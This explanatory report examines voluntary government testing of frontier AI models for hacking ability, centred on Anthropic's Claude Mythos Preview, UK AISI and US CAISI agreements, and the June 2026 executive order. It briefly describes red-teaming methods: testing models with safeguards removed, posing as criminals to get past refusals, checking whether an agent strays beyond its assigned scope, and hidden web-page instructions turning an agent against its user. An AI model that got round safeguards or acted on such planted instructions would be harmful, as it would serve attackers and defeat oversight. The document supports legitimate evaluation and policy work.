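# Voluntary government testing of AI models for cybersecurity, and the turn from regulating AI to using it in national cyber defence

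## What are governments testing for, and why now?

The British government has tested advanced AI models for their ability to break into computer systems since 2023, and the US government since 2024. Both test under voluntary agreements with the developers, often before a model's release. They test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which developers do not build mainly for hacking. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work at the US company Anthropic, write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company did not explicitly train its new model to attack software, and that the skill came with general progress in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. A company that tries to improve a programming assistant may therefore also make it better at hacking, and may find this out only by testing.

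The main parties are these:

- The developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the models and decide when to release them and to whom.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models for the US government from within the federal standards agency, NIST. Until June 2025 it was the US AI Safety Institute.
- The NSA, the National Security Agency, gathers foreign electronic intelligence for the United States and protects the government's most sensitive networks.
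- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps US civilian agencies and the operators of water, power and other infrastructure to defend themselves.
- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, tests models for the British government. Until February 2025 it was the AI Safety Institute.
- The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises British organisations on defending their networks.

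### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a water company has a small program on its website that lets customers submit their meter readings. The programmer set aside room for eight digits but forgot to make the program check the length of each entry. Nobody notices for ten years, because real readings never exceed eight digits. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that weakens its security. It is also a zero-day as long as the program's maintainers do not know about it and so have not written a fix.

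Someone who finds the flaw may be able to do no more than crash the program with an overlong reading. To do more, an attacker has to work out an input that makes the program misbehave in a useful way, such as by running the attacker's own commands. A working method for doing this is called an exploit. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research organisation's review of the public evidence, distinguishes strictly between finding a flaw and exploiting it, because an attack needs both and a model can be much better at one than the other.

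If the maintainers hear of the flaw, they write a patch, the change that removes it. Here, one added line that rejects anything longer than eight digits is enough. Once they publish the patch, anyone can read about the flaw, and every company that uses the program remains vulnerable until it installs the new version.

An AI model can help at each of these stages. In a chat window, it can comment on code that somebody pastes in. It can do far more as an agent, which carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Carlini and colleagues gave their agent a routine to follow on a machine cut off from the internet. The agent reads a program's code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to check, and then either writes a report or concludes that it has found nothing.

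Developers try to control who benefits from this by using safeguards, measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some are refusals that the developer trains into the model, and others are classifiers, separate programs that screen what users type and what the model produces. The safeguards should block a stranger's request for an exploit against the water company but allow the program's maintainers to get help checking their own code. This is difficult because the two requests may use nearly the same words.

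### Dual use

Attackers and defenders both start by finding flaws, such as a missing length check, so security specialists call this capability dual use. Even writing exploits has a defensive purpose, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI cites this as part of the reason Anthropic's model raised relatively few false alarms. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both tried the model, also noted that it could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to repair.

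A capability score alone therefore can't show whether a model is dangerous or useful. That also depends on who can use it, how well the safeguards work, and how fast the owners of vulnerable software install patches. Carlini and colleagues found that the improvements that made their model better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them. They expect defenders to gain more in the end, citing fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs to find crashes. Fuzzers once raised similar fears and are now a standard tool of defence. The comparison is reasonable but loose, because a fuzzer only finds crashes and a person must still write the exploit, while the newest models have improved most at writing exploits. The researchers also say that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release such models carelessly.

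### Four questions under one name

"Cybersecurity testing of AI" may refer to any of four things:

- How well can the model attack?
- How well do its safeguards resist misuse?
- Does the model stay within the scope that its user gave it?
- How well does the developer protect the model itself from theft or hijacking?

The meter program example shows how these tests differ. To measure attack ability, testers give an agent a copy of the program and see whether it can break in. To test safeguards, they pose as criminals and try to persuade the public version of the model to help them. To test whether the model keeps to its scope, they tell the agent to examine only the meter program and watch whether it also enters the neighbouring billing system. To test the model's own security, they check whether an outsider could copy it, use it without permission, or hide instructions in a web page that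 make the agent act against its user.

A good result on one of these tests doesn't guarantee a good result on another. A model that is very capable of cyberattacks may have strong safeguards, and a less capable model may have none.

Governments most often test how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The US executive order of June 2026, EO 14409, also singles out models by their cyber capabilities. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, covers only the model's ability to attack. The testers told the model to attack and gave it the network access to do so, so the results don't show whether it would refuse a criminal's request or attack without instructions.

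Within weeks, the security of the model itself was in question. According to Raconteur's *UK Regulators and Banks to Hold Urgent Meeting on Risks*, Anthropic investigated a claim that outsiders had reached the restricted model through a supplier's systems. Bloomberg had reported that members of a private online forum gained access. Even a thorough test of the model's hacking skill would not have revealed this risk.

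### What Anthropic announced in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of large technology and finance companies, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic stated that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic's previous best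 model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

Outsiders could check little of this at the time. Maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest to keep them from attackers. It published cryptographic hashes of some of its findings, which let readers verify later that a document existed on a given date, but not that a flaw is as serious as claimed. To assess severity, Anthropic relied on security professionals it had hired, who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. This is useful evidence, though it comes from Anthropic's own contractors and covers a small part of the total.

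### What others could confirm

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to Mythos Preview. It could compare the model with earlier ones because, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out, it had been testing the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. AISI confirmed a real advance. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once it had a foothold inside.

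The institute said it could not tell for sure whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company.

By June, Epoch AI had combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test how well models write exploits, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The margin of error was wide, from 3 to 13 months, but even being three months ahead of the trend is a jump.

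The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. The number of serious vulnerabilities on public record in May at 21 notable organisations was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had just committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and a search on that scale with an older model might also have found many flaws. The nearest thing to a controlled comparison comes from curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, whose maintainers had reportedly already checked their code with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had.

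The claim about exploits has held up well, but the claim about discovery remains partly open. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, notes that models were already showing sophisticated cyber capabilities throughout 2025. Before the announcement, UK AISI had already shortened its estimate of how long cyber capabilities take to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI then found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exceeded even the faster rate, but it could not yet determine whether this was a new trend or a single leap.

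### How governments, banks and utilities reacted

Finance ministries and central banks moved first. On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury at short notice. Regulators class all of these banks as important to the stability of the whole financial system, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s AI model scare sparks urgent US warning to bank CEOs*. The officials wanted the banks to know the risk and defend themselves against it. Wall Street banks were also testing the Mythos model internally after the administration urged them to use it to look for their own vulnerabilities, according to a Greek news report, Insider.gr's *ΒοΕ*. The Bank of Canada met with its banks the same week.

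The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, in a dispute over AI safeguards, and the two sides were in court. Even so, on 14 April the White House budget office told Cabinet departments that it was preparing protections so they could begin using Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI*. CISA would normally have led efforts to bring such a tool to infrastructure operators. But the administration had cut the agency's funding and staff over the previous year, and its nominee to run the agency had waited more than a year for Senate confirmation, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026).

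In Britain, the Bank of England, the financial regulator and the Treasury opened talks with the NCSC, and on 15 April two ministers wrote an open letter to business leaders. The letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), warned that AI models were becoming able to do work that had previously required rare expertise. It relied on UK AISI's tests, as did a letter that Ofcom, the communications regulator, sent to operators of essential services a week later. Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses* summarises the ministers as describing the model as "substantially more capable", while Ofcom called it "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities than any model the institute had assessed before.

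The advice that followed was mostly to take familiar measures faster: installing updates, controlling access and keeping logs. UK businesses had room to improve, as only 1% held the government's basic security certificate, according to City AM's *Ministers urge cyber crackdown as Anthropic AI fears grow*. *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), from WaterISAC, the information-sharing body for US water utilities, similarly describes the model as changing the speed and scale of familiar threats without creating a new class of attack.

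Utilities, though, struggle to patch quickly. Much of their equipment runs on software that is years or decades old, and a device that controls machinery is harder to patch than a laptop. Axios also found few infrastructure security firms in the first group with access to Anthropic's Mythos. US power companies, including Duke Energy, spent months asking both Anthropic and the government for access and received it only in late summer, according to Infobae's *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la IA Mythos de Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

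Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that the technology could "crack the whole cyber risk world open". In *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, he argued that no country can seal itself off from these risks. The Bank has therefore called for stronger international coordination on testing frontier models before their wider deployment.

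## How do government testers get access to a model?

Pre-deployment testing, the evaluation of a model before its developer releases it, requires the developer's consent. Only the developer has the model at that stage, and no US federal or British law obliges it to hand the model over to government testers. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a news report on how far AI companies still police themselves, draws a comparison with car safety testing. The US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside and publishes the results. It can buy the cars from a dealer, whereas a government tester can't buy an unreleased frontier model.

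### The agreement

The first American agreements were memoranda of understanding, which set down what two parties intend to do. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, announced one with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. Officials described them as the first of their kind between the US government and the industry, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024). The institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release. The two sides would also jointly study how to measure a model's abilities and risks and how to reduce those risks, according to *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024), a summary by the American National Standards Institute.

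If testers get access before release, the developer can still change the product or delay it in response to what they find. Access after release lets testers examine the version that people use, with its final safeguards.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. If a company delivered its model a day before launch, or not at all, the institute could complain but would have no contract to enforce.

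The arrangement continued after the change of president. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, he presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". But CAISI went on testing models for much the same dangers, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026). A month after the renaming, the administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI the lead in national security evaluations.

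On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit the Action Plan and the commerce secretary's directives. CAISI now had agreements with five developers. Tom's Hardware counted these as every major frontier laboratory in the country, although Meta was not among them. The day before the announcement, the press had reported that the White House was considering requiring models to be reviewed before release. The executive order that followed in June kept participation voluntary.

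When CAISI announced the agreements, it did not say how long its testers have with a model, how much computing power they may use, or whether a developer can object to the publication of a result. The June order provides for up to 30 days of early access, but the agreements are separate from the order, and CAISI's tests may run for longer or shorter.

### What the developer supplies

Suppose the testers want to know whether a new model could attack the water company's meter program. If they ask the version intended for the public, it may refuse, and they still won't know whether it could carry out the attack. Its ability matters despite the refusal, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals or steal the model.

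Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with the safeguards reduced or removed. If a model fails a task with all safeguards removed, testers have reasonable evidence that it lacks the skill, at least with the tools and time they gave it. If some safeguards remain, the model may have failed because it refused the task. CAISI has not said how often developers leave safeguards partly in place.

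After giving testers an early version of a model, the developer may keep training it until launch day and may add or change safeguards. The test results therefore apply to the released version only as far as the two are alike, and outsiders usually can't tell how similar they are.

### Where the tests run, and who takes part

Models without safeguards and some of the test questions need careful handling. An intelligence agency that wants to know whether a model can rediscover one of its secret hacking methods can't send the question to a commercial server. The 2026 agreements therefore allow testing in classified environments, which are computer systems that the government has approved for secret material.

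The developer has secrets of its own, above all the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copied them could run the model. CAISI has looked for technical ways to protect both sides' secrets. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March 2026 CAISI worked with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, on evaluating models while keeping data confidential.

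Evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's testing and give feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. This arrangement makes sense because experts in how nerve agents are made or how power grids fail rarely have early access to models, and the people who know how to get the best performance out of a model rarely have that expertise.

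By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. The figure is hard to interpret because CAISI did not say how many models it covers, how many evaluations dealt with hacking, or how thorough each one was. A model tested both before and after release could count twice. No later official count appears to be public.

### Who learns the results

The developer learns about problems it can fix. CAISI lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements, and the developer decides whether to act on a finding. The announcement gave no example of a change a company had made in response.

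Officials learn what the newest models can do and, as CAISI puts it, the state of international competition. The testing therefore serves a purpose besides safety, since a government that sees American models months before the public does can also judge how far ahead of Chinese models they are.

The public has learned much less. CAISI's published reports include a comparison of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with leading American ones, which appeared in late 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* (2026). The centre later stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began to ask why in August 2026, AP reported. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that same month but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains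 hidden* (2026).

Some work has been published through a partner. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published results for roughly 30 models on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explains that Scale withheld the questions because models do better on widely circulated tests, whose questions end up in training data. This is a good reason to keep the questions secret, but it doesn't apply to the scores.

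Secrecy is easier to justify in cybersecurity, where a detailed account of a successful attack may help someone repeat it. Still, UK AISI's report on Claude Mythos Preview included the model's success rate and the test's limits without giving readers an attack they could use.

### The British institute

The British government set up its institute, UK AISI, in November 2023, around the time it hosted the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute is part of the science and technology department. It has no statutory power to demand a model and relies on voluntary agreements, as CAISI does. Some developers work with both. Microsoft, for example, announced an agreement with UK AISI alongside its American one, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* (2026).

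CAISI receives $10 million a year, which AP puts at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, so the British institute has around $80 million. The British institute also publishes more about individual models, such as the report on Mythos Preview that ministers and Ofcom cited in their letters.

Britain's weakness is that it has no major AI developer, so its testers depend on the goodwill of foreign companies and, as became clear in September 2026, of a foreign government. According to press reports that month, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had finished its own review. In a letter published the same month, UK AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to a model called Mythos 5.1.

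In October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (2026) notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Asked about such a loss, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

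The two institutes have also worked together, publishing a joint report in December 2024 on OpenAI's model o1, which they had tested before its release. On 40 publicly available hacking exercises, the American testers found that o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best other model they tried. Both institutes were also among the ten founding members of an international network launched in November 2024, along with members from Japan, Singapore and the European Union. The network, which has no power over developers, mostly compares methods and runs joint trial tests. This helps because small differences in how testers set up a model can change its score.

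### Money and staff

CAISI received $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two, although the models had become far more capable and the number of companies with agreements had grown from two to five. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, told a House committee in July 2026 that the centre could use more. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reports him saying that the experts who can test these models could easily earn more in the private sector. He would like to bring them into government for limited "tours of duty".

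One problem with this solution is that people with the right experience often gained it at the companies whose models they would test. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Burns moved across the country and gave up his shares in Anthropic to take the job, but held it for only four days. White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute, according to Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post.

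A tester who has worked for a developer may judge its models too kindly, or be suspected of doing so. Giving up shares removes the most obvious financial interest. But if that doesn't satisfy the government, few people with recent experience of frontier models will qualify, and those who do will have to take a large pay cut.

Chris Fall succeeded Burns and resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 21 July 2026). Since then the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director. By October the centre had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

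That month the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to the technology news site The Information, which cited a White House official. The official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former government officials gave AP a similar account and said the new reporting line was informal. Some critics fear politics will influence the centre's findings, or that the White House will soften them to please the industry. Others hope being closer to the president will bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

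### Attempts to put CAISI into law

The White House can rearrange the centre so easily because Congress has never formally authorised it. The executive branch created it, and a later administration could abolish it the same way. Members of both parties want Congress to authorise it.

In February 2026 four senators, two from each party, reintroduced a bill that would give the centre a basis in statute. A Senate committee had approved a version of the bill in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* (2026). In June two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed $100 million a year for the centre in a draft law, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* (2026).

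The House science committee unanimously passed a separate bill on the centre on 25 June, with funding of $20 million a year. Obernolte, who sponsored it, called that amount insufficient and proposed raising it to $100 million and lifting a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. He then withdrew both amendments because, he acknowledged, nobody yet knew the right figures, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The figures are hard to estimate because the cost of testing depends on how many models arrive, how long a serious attempt at an attack takes, and how much of the computing the developers provide, and CAISI has published none of this.

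Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills the committee approved had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was unclear what they would do about AI. On 24 November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that Obernolte still hoped to pass the legislation before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027. By the beginning of December there was no sign that Congress had put the centre into law.

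A statute would make the centre harder to abolish and would probably give it more money, but not necessarily more access to models. Under the June draft, the centre would write voluntary guidelines, evaluate AI systems and monitor progress, which is close to what it does already.

### Why developers take part

Developers employ many more AI specialists than CAISI does, but they lack the government's secret knowledge of weapons and foreign hacking. Government testing may be the only way for a company to find out whether its model could help an enemy state. When Microsoft signed, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that testing also helps the company stay ahead of risks such as AI-driven cyberattacks and builds trust in the technology.

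A company may also expect that cooperating now will make compulsory testing less likely. No developer has given this as a motive, but it is plausible because reports of a possible compulsory review appeared just before the May announcement. Companies can take part even when they have poor relations with other parts of the government. Anthropic, for example, renegotiated its agreement with CAISI during its court dispute with the Pentagon.

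These advantages also give the government some leverage, since a developer that refused to cooperate would lose them. According to AP, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that the company sees some value in the testing.

### Does dependence keep testers quiet?

A developer that dislikes a published report can deliver its next model late, leave more of the safeguards in place or end the agreement. The testers would then know less about the next model, which is likely to be more dangerous than the last. Even a conscientious tester could therefore soften a report to protect future access.

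Whether this happens is much harder to establish. CAISI's report on DeepSeek was unflattering, but anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI did not need the company's consent and had no access to lose. UK AISI does need Anthropic's goodwill, but the main finding of its report on Mythos Preview was that the model was unusually good at attacking networks, and Anthropic had just said so itself. A better test would be a report, published over a company's objections, that found its safeguards had failed or its model was more dangerous than it had claimed.

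UK AISI's letter about Mythos 5.1 comes a little closer, since it was not good publicity for Anthropic. But the letter was about access and contained no findings about a model.

Nothing in the public record connects CAISI's silence in 2026 to pressure from a developer, though the silence might look like the strongest evidence for the worry. The centre lost two directors in that period and the White House was taking a closer interest in it, either of which could explain the silence. The joint report on o1 also shows that the 2024 agreements allowed some results about a partner's model to be published. To settle the matter, outsiders would need to see the agreements' terms on publication and compare what testers told the developers with what they told the public.

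Private evaluation firms are in an even weaker position. Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives have both promoted such firms as a check on their companies, but the companies can limit the firms' access or do without them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, told AP that the growth of internal and private testing leaves the purpose of government evaluators unclear. Government evaluators do have some advantages that a private firm would struggle to match, such as classified knowledge and a budget that doesn't come from the companies they test.

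## What does the US order of June 2026 set up?

President Trump signed EO 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Most of the order is about using AI to defend government and private networks, but Section 3, which is less than a page long, is about testing. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to the most capable models. The scheme is separate from CAISI's agreements with developers. Section 3 does not mention CAISI, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only one of several bodies the three lead agencies must consult.

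### What Section 3 provides

The test is a "classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a set of tasks given to different models under the same conditions to compare their scores. This one measures "advanced cyber capabilities", so it would not pick out a model that could help someone make a nerve agent but was poor at hacking. A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not give a figure for the threshold or describe the tasks. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its own model did.

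The order doesn't make the label depend on the developer's consent. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reported an objection from Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group. He said a developer can decline to hand over a model but can't decline the label or contest the secret test behind it. He is right about the text, because the agencies can test any model they can get hold of, including one already on sale, and under Section 5 the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. But the label doesn't by itself oblige a developer to do anything.

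The director of the NSA makes the final decision, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. The order is less clear about what this decision covers. The sentence that assigns it begins "Such a determination", and the only determination mentioned before it is where to set the threshold. Most commentators assume that the director also decides which models have crossed the threshold. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, interprets the sentence as giving the director the power to decide when to share assessments with developers. The wording could matter if the agencies disagreed about a particular model, because on the narrowest reading the director sets the threshold but does not decide whether a model has crossed it.

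Participating developers can ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, on terms that protect their secrets and restrict how officials use the model. They can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. For example, a power company might use it to look for flaws in its control software before criminals have a similar tool.

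The order counts the 30 days back from the release to these partners, because it places the government's access before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Many news reports mistakenly count back from general release, including those from Breaking Defense and CBS News. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) makes the same mistake when it describes the arrangement as "pre-public access". Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to banks and water companies on 1 September and to everyone else on 1 October. The government's access could begin on 2 August. If the 30 days were counted from general release, it would begin on 1 September, the same day the banks got the model.

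The government therefore sees a model before the companies that need it for defence. The order sets no length for the partners' stage, so the public might get the model a day after the partners do or several months later. It also sets no minimum for the government's access, so a developer could give officials three days and still be within the 30 days.

The final clause of Section 3 bars anyone from treating the section as authority for a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. This is narrower than Defense One's account, in which the order forbids agencies to impose such requirements at all. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and agencies would keep any relevant powers they have under other laws. Export controls, for example, can restrict who uses a model. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a dispute over export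 controls, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The administration later lifted the restrictions.

The order attaches no consequence to a bad test result. If testers found that a new model could shut down a regional power grid, they could warn the developer and ask it to wait, but Section 3 gives them no power to make it wait.

### How 90 days became 30

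The administration dropped the mandatory reviews it had reportedly considered, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). In May the Washington Post reported a dispute between the spy agencies and the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department, over who should do the testing. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) took the plans for the order as a sign that the White House preferred the intelligence agencies.

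Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. The draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed in full, would have allowed the government up to 90 days of access. Participation was already voluntary in that draft, and its licensing clause was identical to the one in the final order, so the industry did not win either as a late concession.

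Accounts of why Trump changed his mind differ. Politico reported, according to Gizmodo, that the heads of the leading AI companies could not attend the ceremony. Politico also reported that David Sacks, who had led the administration's work on AI, had taken the industry's concerns to Trump the night before. Sacks argued that the companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become compulsory. Trump's longtime ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged Trump to sign.

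Some industry officials pushed for 14 days, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. The order Trump signed in private on 2 June set the number at 30. Sacks called the change "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger argument. A comparison of the two texts mostly supports Cooksey. Apart from the number of days, the main change to Section 3 is that the agencies now consult NIST through the Commerce secretary instead of directly.

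The number of days still matters, because the leading developers release new models every few months, and a model held back for 90 days could be out of date soon after its launch. A company can fit 30 days into its own final checks if it has a nearly finished model to hand over. But the shorter period gives testers a third as long to try difficult attacks, and the developer has less time to fix whatever they find.

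### The unpublished framework

The White House says the agencies met their 1 August deadline. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that two days after the deadline an official confirmed the tests were final, but did not explain what metrics the government would use or how it would report results. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, the document that sets out how the voluntary scheme works. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) pointed out that the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official replied that the government does not have to "broadcast" everything that is unclassified.

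OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On 4 August officials went through the framework with staff from these and other companies. Those who attended agreed to the arrangement, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported. Companies that were not invited had to rely on the press, as the public did. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which draws on unnamed people briefed on the meetings. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that the White House told developers on 4 August that it would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter because their developers publish the parameters.

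| Detail | Status |
|---|---|
| Taking part is voluntary, and access lasts up to 30 days | Official, in the order |
| The benchmark and the threshold are classified | Official, in the order |
| The agencies finished the framework by early August | Official, from a White House official |
| It covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly | Unnamed sources, Axios |
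| It leaves out open-weight models and does not restrict them after release | Unnamed sources, Axios; Nextgov/FCW also reports the exclusion |
| The government keeps models in high-security environments, limits which employees can use them and logs their access | Unnamed sources, Axios |
| Officials from several offices carry out the review | Unnamed sources, Axios |
| Developers should submit versions close to the one they will release | Unnamed sources, Axios |
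| Which developers take part, and which organisations are trusted partners | Unknown, unless a company chooses to say |
| What officials do after a worrying result | Unknown |

If the sources are right, the framework defines a covered model differently from the order, which uses a threshold for hacking ability. "National security risks" could include much more than hacking, and "state of the art" depends on what other companies have released. A model that counts as state of the art in August may no longer count in December, even if its hacking ability hasn't changed. The people who spoke to Axios may have simplified a more careful definition.

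Testing nearly finished models, as requested, would make the results a better guide to the released version. But a developer that submits its model just before release has the least time, and probably the least desire, to change it.

The exclusion of open-weight models is harder to defend as a security measure. The order itself makes no such exception. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't withdraw them, and anyone can remove the safeguards, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. The administration's reasons concern competition and use. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said on the day of the meeting that he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI. The administration has also argued that open models cost less and let agencies use AI without sending sensitive information to an outside company. The exclusion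 may do little harm in the short term, because the models that alarmed officials in 2026 were closed ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, and an American framework could not compel Chinese developers to submit their open models in any case. The risk will grow if American open models catch up, because officials would then first test a dangerous model on the day attackers could download it.

### The attempt to obtain the text

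Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) also seeks the names of the participants, the terms on which they take part and the legal authority for the scheme. The group asks for a fast answer, arguing that the records lose their value within weeks because new models are already going through the review.

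In mid-September the White House science office released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. They showed little except that Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

On 30 October the government sent the group a list of 30 further records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a report on the list by the small news site Bot Mutiny, describes one record as a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another is a draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing.

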